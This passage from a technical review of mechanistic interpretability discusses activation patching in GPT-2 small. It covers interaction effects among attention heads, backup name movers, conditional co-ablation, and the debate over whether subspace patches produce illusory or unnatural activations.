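| Layer 3, head 0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| Layer 4, head 11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

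Head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9) has the largest PIE in the model, but INT cancels nearly all of it. For head 6 in the same layer, which is a name mover, INT more than cancels the PIE. Noising this head therefore raises the logit difference, and a researcher using only the noising score would class it among the most harmful heads in the model.

For these heads, the denoising and clean runs differ in more than one way. In the denoising run, L9H9's clean output supports "Mary" in a sentence about three other people. No other name mover is writing "Mary", and the copy-suppression head has no earlier "Mary" to attend to. In the clean run, the other name movers are active, and the suppression responds to what they all write. INT measures the combined effect of these differences, but not how much each contributes.

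By contrast, the heads that detect the repeated name and pass that information on have a PIE close to zero, and almost all of their noising score is interaction. The choice of prompts nearly guarantees this, because these heads matter only when "Mary" and "John" are both there to choose between, and the ABC prompt contains neither name.

The PIE also varied widely between prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation was larger than its average.

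### Patching several components together

Researchers use single scores to choose groups of components, and they test circuits by ablating everything outside the group. This adds another kind of interaction. If *A* and *B* are two components, the loss from noising both is

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{A,B\}) = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A,B)$$

The set after *Y* lists the patched components, so $Y(\varnothing)$ is the clean run. The last term, xINT, is the cross-component interaction, which is how much one component's noising score changes when the other is already patched. Its signs are opposite to those of INT. xINT is −1 in an AND gate, because each input matters less once the other is patched, and +1 in an OR gate, because each matters more.

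The S-inhibition heads depend on signals from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, and all 36 pairs between these groups have a negative xINT. The largest in magnitude is between the S-inhibition head in layer 8 and the induction head in layer 5 from the table. Their separate scores of 1.21 and 1.08 add up to 2.30, but noising both heads together gives a score of only 1.79.

Four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, and all four have a negative INT, as one might expect of a redundant head. But when Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the scores of three of these four heads hardly changed. Head 2 in layer 10, which copies both names about equally, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 2 in layer 11 went from −0.36 to +0.24, from harming the task to helping. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight by the size of their direct effect after the ablation,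 and a head can have a large effect afterwards without having changed much.

Adding up single-head scores can also underestimate a group's combined effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the individual effects of eleven IOI heads, the name movers and their backups, add up to 0.67 logits, but ablating all eleven together has an effect of 1.30 logits. For a random set of eleven heads, the sum was about equal to the combined effect.

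Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar case in the MLP layers of the Greater-Than circuit. Hanna and colleagues had described the early layers largely as a chain in which later layers rely on earlier ones. Ablating layer 1 reduces performance by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 reduces it by 0.517, but ablating both reduces it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. In a pure chain, the joint reduction would be smaller than the sum, so each layer must partly compensate when only the other is ablated.

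### Removing more heads does less damage

Interactions between components can be large enough to give paradoxical results. Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. Noising all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain the difference.

The effect of noising the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, so they help. Once the circuit is gone, noising them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The difference between these two effects, −2.52, is the cross-component interaction between the circuit and the other heads.

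Shi and colleagues had seen something similar when they ablated edges instead of heads. For both IOI and Greater-Than, removing the whole model had less effect than removing the published circuit when they replaced activations with those from a counterfactual prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

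The usual faithfulness test has the same weakness because it ablates everything outside the circuit at once. The 118 heads outside the circuit have a combined effect of 1.44 logits only while the circuit works normally. That figure combines their individual scores with the interactions among them, so the interactions could in principle cancel a large contribution.

### Interactions among three or more

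Interactions can also involve more than two components. Suppose any one of three heads can produce the answer. Noising one or two of them changes nothing, so all single scores and pairwise interactions are zero. The loss appears only when all three are noised, and the formula assigns it to a separate term for the triple. A set of *n* components has 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 interaction terms for groups of two or more, far too many to measure for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

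Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 combinations of ablating or keeping ten of the IOI heads. For each pair, they looked for the state of the other eight heads in which the two cooperated most (synergy) and the state in which they could best replace each other (redundancy).

| Pair of groups | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
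| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |

The first two rows fit the published circuit, where the first pair works in sequence and the second in parallel. The name movers have both kinds of relationship, and a single number per pair would not distinguish the two.

Aghilar and colleagues prove that such blurring can be complete. Their example has three random binary inputs and an output that is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. The three inputs together determine the output, but any two alone carry no information about it. Some standard measures give every pair a score of zero, which hides the dependence. Others give scores of plus or minus a quarter, which suggest pairwise relationships that don't exist.

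### Rocks, bottles and a boulder

Philosophers knew of these difficulties before activation patching existed. Patching relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, roughly that *C* caused *E* if *E* wouldn't have happened without *C*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies three well-known problems with this idea to interpretability.

The first is overdetermination, as in Pearl's example of the two soldiers. In Mueller's version, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. By the counterfactual test, neither rock was a cause. As with the OR gate, each rock has an NIE of 0 and a PIE of 1.

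In an example of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Mueller's example in language models is backup heads, which take over when another head is ablated. He writes that ordinary ablation would find the first cause and miss the second. Strictly, though, it should miss both, because the bottle still breaks without Suzy's rock. Ablation usually still detects the first head because the backup is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

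Denoising helps more with overdetermination than with preemption. When two components are both active in the clean run and either is enough to produce the behavior, restoring either one recovers it. But if a backup head wrote almost nothing in the clean run, denoising has almost nothing to restore and can also miss it.

The third problem is that counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but it would be odd to say the boulder saved the hiker's life, since without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, one head may strongly affect a second, which may strongly affect the output, even though patching the first doesn't change the output.

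INT doesn't necessarily reveal when a component's direct and downstream effects cancel. If a head adds 1 to the output directly and causes a later component to subtract 1, and the effects are additive, then PIE, NIE and INT are all zero. Patching each path separately would show both effects.

Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, in which earlier researchers had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists, built from learned features instead of heads. The circuit contained a layer 3 feature that responds to things in sequence, but nothing led into it because the researchers had kept only what measurably changed the final output. When Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the metric, he found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for series of numbers, to features for increasing series. He recommends keeping at least some of these local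 dependencies, although keeping all of them would make the graph too large to read.

When he wrote, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought that several causes of the same effect would usually add up, which leaves each with a measurable share. That share can be small, since L9H9 has a PIE of 2.575 and an NIE of 0.294. L9H9 isn't a clear example of simultaneous overdetermination, though, because INT doesn't distinguish heads that were already doing the same work from heads that changed their behaviour after the patch.

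### Should researchers remove the interaction?

To avoid any distortion of the noising score by INT, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by PIE instead, but this produced different mistakes. The noising ranking puts all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26. The PIE ranking leaves out eight of them and barely includes the ninth, at rank 19, even though the S-inhibition heads depend on signals from these heads. The noising ranking, however, moves the four backup heads that resemble name movers from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128.

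Choosing counterfactuals that keep INT small doesn't solve the problem either, because the two scores can agree even when the list of components is incomplete. With the names swapped, the two rankings nearly agree, but the noising ranking leaves out all four induction heads, including the one it ranks second with ABC prompts. The repeated name is in the same position in both prompts, so the outputs of these heads differ little between them.

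Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore argue for measuring and interpreting INT. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015). *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* made the same case to medical researchers, using clownfish as an example. All clownfish are born male, and in each group one adult becomes female and mates with a male. The group of males is the exposure, the change of sex is the intermediate step, and the offspring are the outcome. Offspring require both a male and a female, so the whole effect is interaction. Subtracting the interaction would lead to the conclusion that the change of sex contributes nothing to reproduction.

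In the IOI circuit, PIE and INT together roughly sort the heads by role. Name movers have a positive PIE and a negative INT. The heads that prepare the signal have a PIE near zero and a positive INT, while the negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT. Measuring both takes one noising run and one denoising run per component, about twice the work of patching in one direction.

But researchers could interpret these patterns only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, partly by ablating them in groups. A positive INT can mean different things. The signal-preparing heads and the negative name movers both have one. When an S-inhibition head is ablated, the signal-preparing heads matter less because the head that used their output is gone. The negative name movers do less harm, which gives xINT the opposite sign. The values would be even harder to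 interpret in a model whose heads don't fall into such distinct groups.

A small INT doesn't guarantee that a patching score is reliable either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues hope that measuring INT will show researchers when they can trust their conclusions without searching through combinations of components. But head 2 in layer 11, which switched from harming the task to helping it, has an INT of only 0.002. INT compares a fully clean setting with a fully counterfactual one, and a head's score can be the same in both even if the head behaves quite differently when only the name movers are missing.

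## Can components hidden by backup be recovered?

A researcher has to remove the name movers to learn that head 2 in layer 11 starts to help when they are gone. Wang and colleagues removed these three heads because they already knew that the heads did the same job. For a behaviour that nobody has analysed, the obvious alternative is to try every combination of components.

### The cost of trying every combination

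GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each one alone takes 144 ablations. The numbers of pairs and triples are

$$\binom{144}{2} = \frac{144 \times 143}{2} = 10{,}296 \qquad\qquad \binom{144}{3} = \frac{144 \times 143 \times 142}{6} = 487{,}344$$

Testing all of these would be slow but feasible. But a search for the three name movers plus one backup has to cover sets of four heads, of which there are about 17 million. Sets of all sizes combined number about 2 × 10⁴³. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads, which form 22 billion triples. Even GPT-2 small has about 512 million pairs if the search uses edges instead of heads.

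Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search is guaranteed to account for every interaction, but that it is infeasible for the models people most want to understand. Methods that use less compute must leave most combinations untested.

### A backup that looks like an irrelevant head

Gong and colleagues prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that scores from the intact model can't always replace the search. Their example has a primary path, a backup head *b* and an irrelevant head *n*. The support for the right answer is

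$$\text{support} = q + (1-q)\,b$$

where *q* is 1 if the primary path is present and 0 if it is missing. Both heads have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0.

With the primary path present, the support is 1 whatever *b* is, so ablating *b* changes nothing and the gradient with respect to *b* is 1 − *q* = 0. The same is true of *n*, which doesn't appear in the formula. Any score based on a single head's activation, gradient and ablation effect is therefore identical for *b* and *n*. Once the primary path is removed, ablating *b* reduces the support from 1 to 0, while ablating *n* still does nothing.

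### Conditional co-ablation

The method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, tests each candidate with and without the primary path:

1. Choose a primary set, such as the three name movers. The other 141 heads are the candidates.
2. Ablate each candidate alone in the intact model and measure how far the logits move.
3. Remove the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still missing, ablate each candidate again and measure how far the logits move from those recorded in step 3.
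5. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the candidates by the difference.

In symbols, the score of a candidate *u* for a primary set *S* is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2\Big]$$

Here $\delta z_u$ and $\delta z_{u|S}$ are the changes in the logits in steps 2 and 4. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change by its variance across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts. The variance weights each token *i* by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model, and $\bar{v}$ is the average change with the same weights.

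If a head's effect grows from 0.02 to 0.12, it scores 0.10. A head whose effect stays at 0.50 scores 0, however important it is. The measure doesn't require a known correct answer, but it is unsigned, so a head can score highly if it starts to hurt the model's performance.

Besides the clean run, the method takes 283 runs over the IOI prompts, two for each candidate and one for the primary set. It took about six seconds for GPT-2 small on one GPU and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately would take 567 runs and measure only interactions between pairs.

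A candidate has seven interactions with a primary set of three heads: three with single heads, three with pairs and one with all three together. The change in the candidate's effect on the logits is exactly the sum of these seven interactions. A researcher can therefore get the sum without measuring each interaction, but can't determine from it how much each one contributes, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

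### How well it finds the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking puts the eight documented backup name movers near the top. They used zero ablation and scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
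| Gradient estimate with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Growth as a ratio instead of a difference | Both | 0.984 |
| Output strength rises and falls with the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the states before and after the removal. Even the gradient estimate reached 0.938 when the researchers took the difference between its values in the two states.

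A value of 0.941 still means that about eight of the 133 other heads rank above a typical backup. Only four of the eight backups are in the top eight places, and about six are in the top twenty.

The last two rows of the table weaken the argument that finding backup heads requires ablation. The proof covers scores computed from one head in isolation, but a researcher can also compare a head's output with the name movers' outputs or check whether the head attends to "Mary". Both methods found the documented backups about as well as conditional co-ablation did, without any ablation. The attention check requires already knowing what a name mover does, while the output comparison requires only the primary set.

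The ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Removing just one name mover gave 0.94, but removing four unrelated heads along with the correct set lowered the score to 0.74.

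Normalisation doesn't explain the result either. With the normalisation factors held fixed, the backups kept about four-fifths of their growth. The ROC-AUC rose to 0.983 because the other heads' scores fell.

### Does it complete the circuit?

To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the full model and a circuit, then compared how much the logit difference fell in each. They used the gap between the two falls to measure the circuit's incompleteness. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding the documented backups instead reduced it to 0.30, and adding random heads raised it to 0.50.

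Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal shrank the gap even further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the right heads are in the circuit. The test also covers only one removal, whereas Wang and colleagues' criterion requires the circuit and the model to agree whichever subset of the circuit is removed from both.

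Another test compares the effect of removing the method's eight heads along with the name movers to the effect of removing the eight documented backups. If the method has found the backups, the effects should be the same. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, which is more than a third of the intact model's logit difference of 2.57. Random sets came within 1.24, though Gong and colleagues call the method's result a close match. The match was better for the whole output distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random sets.

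They also removed the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups fixed and 0.27 when they held random heads fixed. The selected heads evidently matter for the repair, though sets chosen by other rankings produced larger losses.

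### Other models and other mechanisms

No other model has a list of documented backups, so Gong and colleagues needed a different test. They used sequences of random tokens that repeat once, which a model can continue with its induction heads. In eight models from six families, they removed the four strongest induction heads (the primary set) together with the ten other heads that ranked highest. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads. The ratio of the damage ranged from 1.9 in Pythia-160M to 22 in Qwen2.5-7B.

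But removing any important head damages the model, whether or not the head is a backup. On average, the gradient estimate from the intact model did slightly better than conditional co-ablation, with a ratio of 6.9 against 6.7. Ranking by single ablation also did better in three of the eight models. The experiment shows that conditional co-ablation finds important heads, but not that it finds heads other methods miss.

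A more direct test in GPT-2 small held each head at its intact output to measure how much it contributes to repair. The test covered four kinds of primary set, with three sentence or sequence forms for each. The rank correlation between a head's contribution and its growth score was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

The method also needs an analyst to supply the primary set. This was the easier part for IOI, because the name movers have the largest direct effects on the logits. But an analyst who ranked heads by noising with ABC prompts would have mistaken one of the three name movers for a harmful head.

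### Combining noising with denoising

Chen, Yang and colleagues sorted the edges of the IOI circuit into AND, OR and additive (ADDER) gates. They also offer a way to find redundant components without choosing a primary set. They first examine which edges each kind of search can find.

Noising has trouble with OR gates because each input covers for the other. What a search does about this depends on the method:

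- Gradient methods score each edge with all the others intact, so both edges score about zero and neither enters the circuit.
- ACDC keeps only the edge that it tests last.
- Mask learning keeps one edge, because a second would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. Which one it keeps depends on the starting values.

Denoising has the opposite strengths. It finds both edges of an OR gate but has trouble with AND gates.

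The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains every AND edge, every additive edge and one edge from each OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues test completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking that the behaviour collapses, which is simpler than Wang and colleagues' test. The smallest circuit that passes contains every OR edge, every additive edge and only one edge from each AND gate.

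To get both properties, they run both interventions and add the effects. In ACDC, an edge is dropped only if

$$\Delta D_{\text{noising}} + \Delta D_{\text{denoising}} < \tau$$

where each term is the increase in KL divergence from the corresponding unpatched run. With a threshold of 0.05, an OR edge with increases of 0 and 0.08 stays, and so does an AND edge with 0.08 and 0. An edge with 0.01 for each goes. For gradient methods they add the two estimates, and for mask learning they train two masks separately and average them. This roughly doubles the work, however many components the model has.

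They tested it in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and an agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing same-sized circuits found by noising alone. The gap was widest for the gradient method, as the theory predicts.

Repeated searches also agreed more closely. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the number of edges on which two runs differed fell by about 22 with ACDC, 90 with mask learning and 5 with the gradient method. These are absolute reductions, so they don't show what share of the disagreement went away.

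Faithfulness improved with the gradient method but hardly changed with the others. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. The mix of gates also depends on the search method. ACDC found about equal numbers of the three kinds of edge, while mask learning found mostly additive ones, so the proportions are weak evidence about the model itself.

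Denoising can recover a head that duplicates work another head is already doing, but not one that stays dormant until another head is missing. Conditional co-ablation can find both kinds of backup, but only those for the primary set that the researcher chose to remove.

### Which IOI heads are the backups?

Gong and colleagues' results suggest that the documented backups take over when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead patched the name movers with activations from ABC prompts, and three of the four backups that most resemble name movers hardly responded. The table gives each head's noising effect on the logit difference in their experiment.

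| Head | Behaviour according to Wang and colleagues | Name movers intact | Name movers patched | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 2 | Favours the first "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |
| Layer 10, head 2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| Layer 10, head 6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| Layer 11, head 9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
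| Layer 9, head 7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| Layer 10, head 1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| Layer 9, head 0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |

The results conflict less when the eight heads are averaged. The average effect rises from 0.056 to 0.189 in this table and from 0.046 to 0.102 in Gong and colleagues' experiment, so the group as a whole becomes more important in both. But in this table, two heads account for about four-fifths of the increase, and neither closely resembles a name mover.

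The type of ablation may explain the rest. Zero ablation deletes everything a name mover writes, including whatever raises the logits of names in general, while patching from an ABC prompt leaves that part in place. A head that compensates for the loss of that part could therefore contribute more under zero ablation but not under ABC patching.

One of Gong and colleagues' measurements is consistent with this. Less than 1% of each backup's effect, by their measure of size, lay in the direction that separates the two names.

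They repeated the ranking with other replacement values, and the ROC-AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974, so the result doesn't depend on using zeros. However, they took those values from IOI prompts and pooled all token positions, most of which don't come just before a name. None of these replacements reliably preserves the general push towards a name, so the check doesn't rule out the explanation.

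Ablation type can't fully explain why the two results differ, though, because Wang and colleagues also replaced the name movers' outputs with averages over ABC prompts and still saw other heads take over. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the logits, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured its total effect, which includes the responses of later heads.

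In Gong and colleagues' data, the size of the backup effect depends on how it is measured, even when the ablation stays the same. After they removed the name movers, the eight backups' direct contributions to the logit difference rose by 1.11 in total, from 0.57 to 1.68, but the effects of ablating the same heads one at a time rose by only about 0.45 in total. A likely reason is that the remaining heads partly compensate when one backup is also ablated.

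The two studies also used different prompts. Gong and colleagues used a single sentence frame for their main result, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the full set of templates from Wang and colleagues.

Separating these explanations would take one experiment that runs both zero ablation and ABC patching on the same prompts and records each head's direct effect, total effect and change in the whole output. Until someone runs it, "backup name mover" is best read as a label for two properties that don't always occur together: behaving like a name mover, and becoming more important when the name movers are removed. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, only head 6 in layer 10 clearly has both.

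## Can a patch put the model into a state it never reaches on its own?

A patched run mixes activations from two prompts. Suppose a researcher takes a name mover's output from the ABC prompt about Anna, Peter and Susan and puts it into the run on the IOI prompt about Mary and John. The head's output now carries information about people who aren't represented in the rest of the residual stream. Each part is an ordinary activation, but no prompt produces the two together. Later components may respond to this mixture in a way they never do in an ordinary run. In the worst case, the patched run produces the answer the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism the model doesn't use in ordinary runs.

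Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such mixtures are hard to avoid when a patch replaces some of the numbers in an activation vector. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), which are both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. Mixtures are always natural only if every value of one number can occur with every value of the others.

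The same reasoning applies to whole heads. Replacing one head's output is guaranteed to produce a state the model can reach on its own only if that output can occur with any combination of outputs from the other heads. On IOI it usually can't, because many heads respond to the same names.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a component. A model can store information along a direction, which is a fixed combination of many neurons. Researchers can replace an activation's value along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can mislead them.

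Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between prompts but is causally disconnected, meaning it does not affect any later computation. The second would change the output, but it is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every prompt. Prompt A gives (2, 0) and prompt B gives (−2, 0). Patching either number alone from A into B does not change the output, because the first has no effect and the second is the same in both.

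Now the researcher patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1). Each activation is the sum of a part along the diagonal and a part at right angles to it:

$$A:\ (2,0) = (1,1) + (1,-1) \qquad\qquad B:\ (-2,0) = (-1,-1) + (-1,1)$$

The patch takes the diagonal part from A and keeps the other part from B:

$$(1,1) + (-1,1) = (0,2)$$

The patch sets the dormant number to 2, a value no prompt gives it, and the output changes. The prompts differ in the disconnected number, and patching along the diagonal turns that difference into a change in the dormant number.

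This can have the same effect on the output as patching the real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its hidden layer is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the output normally depends only on the third. Patching the third number from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) instead gives a hidden layer of (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

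### The MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in the IOI circuit. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that carries this signal. DAS trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it gives the desired output. They patched between sentences that begin "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", aiming to make the model choose the wrong name.

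They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer. That MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes little to the task.

This MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on what it writes. These dimensions form the null space. The researchers split each trained direction into a null-space part and a remainder, and patched along each separately. A fall of more than 100% means the average logit difference now favours the wrong name.

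| What they patched | MLP: fall in logit difference | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: fall in logit difference | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 0% | 124% | 55% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 4.2% | 141% | 75% |
| Its remainder only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63% |
| Its null-space part only | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP even helps the model slightly. In the residual stream, the trained direction keeps nearly all of its effect without the null-space part. (No dimension of the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so here the null space contains the dimensions that the three name movers' queries ignore.)

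Overfitting probably doesn't explain the MLP result, because the researchers tested the directions on new names and a new sentence template. They also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, patched along it, and added only the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This direction had an even stronger effect, so the effect depends more on where the layer is than on what it has learned.

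Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the stream, so some direction among its neurons varies with the signal. The MLP can also write in any direction of the stream, including the one the later component reads, so DAS only has to combine the neuron direction that varies with the signal and one that writes to the later component.

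They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP with an activation from "The Colosseum is in" could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

The result also affects fact editing, in which researchers change an MLP's output weights so that the model states a different fact. Makelov and colleagues proved that each of their patches has a matching edit that gives the same MLP output at the patched token. This could explain why earlier researchers managed to edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them. A successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

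### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reproduced the main IOI results in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, but they object to calling them an illusion. They argue that models spread information over many neurons and that nothing in training keeps it out of the null space, so a direction the model really uses will usually have a null-space part too. They regard such directions as facts about the network that a good method should find.

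They illustrate this with the copying network. Everyone agrees that the third hidden number, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. This direction splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). If a researcher patches only along the remainder, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore wrongly reject this direction.

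However, this calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to a length of 1 before patching, which raises the output to 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The illusory diagonal also passes the rescaled test, because a network with one output has only one direction outside the null space. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

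They also consider the MLP result a failure to find anything, because the patch flipped only 4% of answers. A percentage fall in logit difference can look large when little has changed. For instance, the logit difference halves if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 small's average logit difference was about 3.3 here, so a 47% fall is roughly 1.5 logits. Counting flipped answers is also too strict a test for a single component. In Wu, Geiger and colleagues' own experiments, training a direction in any one attention head of layer 8 flipped 0% of answers, even though two of those heads are S-inhibition heads.

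Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. It isn't surprising that training can find a direction that produces one particular answer, and that direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when the direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

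The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of the model's mechanism. The copying network can also be described as computing *x* − *x* + *x*. One diagonal of the first two hidden numbers contributes *x* to the output and the other contributes −*x*, so patching along only one of them stops the two from cancelling. On this description, the patched diagonal is a real route whose contribution is normally cancelled by the other.

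Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy network doesn't rule this out, and that the MLP in GPT-2 small could contain two such routes. They think this is unlikely, because every MLP between two communicating components would then need a pair of routes that cancel almost exactly. They also treat heads and MLP layers as meaningful units, since the two tend to perform different functions.

The direction is useful for controlling the output on either view. But if the goal is to learn how GPT-2 small solves IOI, the experiment with random weights is a good reason to side with Makelov and colleagues. If a layer with random weights contains an equally effective direction, finding one in the trained layer isn't evidence that the layer learned to carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching directions in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at that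 token, and checking which components write to the direction and read from it.

### When does an unnatural state matter?

To find out how common unnatural states are, Grant and colleagues compared altered activations with natural ones in language models of seven to eight billion parameters. They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. They tested three methods: DAS; adding the average difference in activations between two kinds of prompt; and rebuilding activations from features learned by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into simpler parts). With all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was.

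They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. A change that lies in the null space of the next layer has no effect on that layer's output. Similarly, if later layers respond only to a value's sign, replacing 5 with 2 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the model behaves as before.

This is compatible with the result from Makelov and colleagues. Their patch uses variation in the null space to determine how far to push the activation along a dormant direction, which lies outside the null space and does affect the output.

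Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which an unnatural state can mislead a researcher. The network assigns an input to class A if its three hidden units sum to more than zero. Class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class B inputs activate none. If a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the class B activations, the network assigns them all to class A, as predicted. But for one of the two kinds of class B input, the sum comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates.

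When Grant and colleagues moved this activation to the nearest mixture of class A activations, the network no longer assigned it to class A. They conclude that the original effect came from the unnatural state. The check is less informative than it seems, because the nearest mixture is halfway between two kinds of class A input, and no input produces that activation either.

An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, another signal can push the decision towards a third class, C. That signal has to exceed 1.25 with natural activations but only 0.75 after the patch, because the third unit already supplies part of the required input. A researcher who tests the patch only with signals below 0.75 will miss this effect.

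### Training the patch to stay close to natural activations

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch they work out which values the patched activation should represent, such as "the first name repeats". They then average natural activations that have those values and penalise the distance between this average and the patched activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})\right)$$

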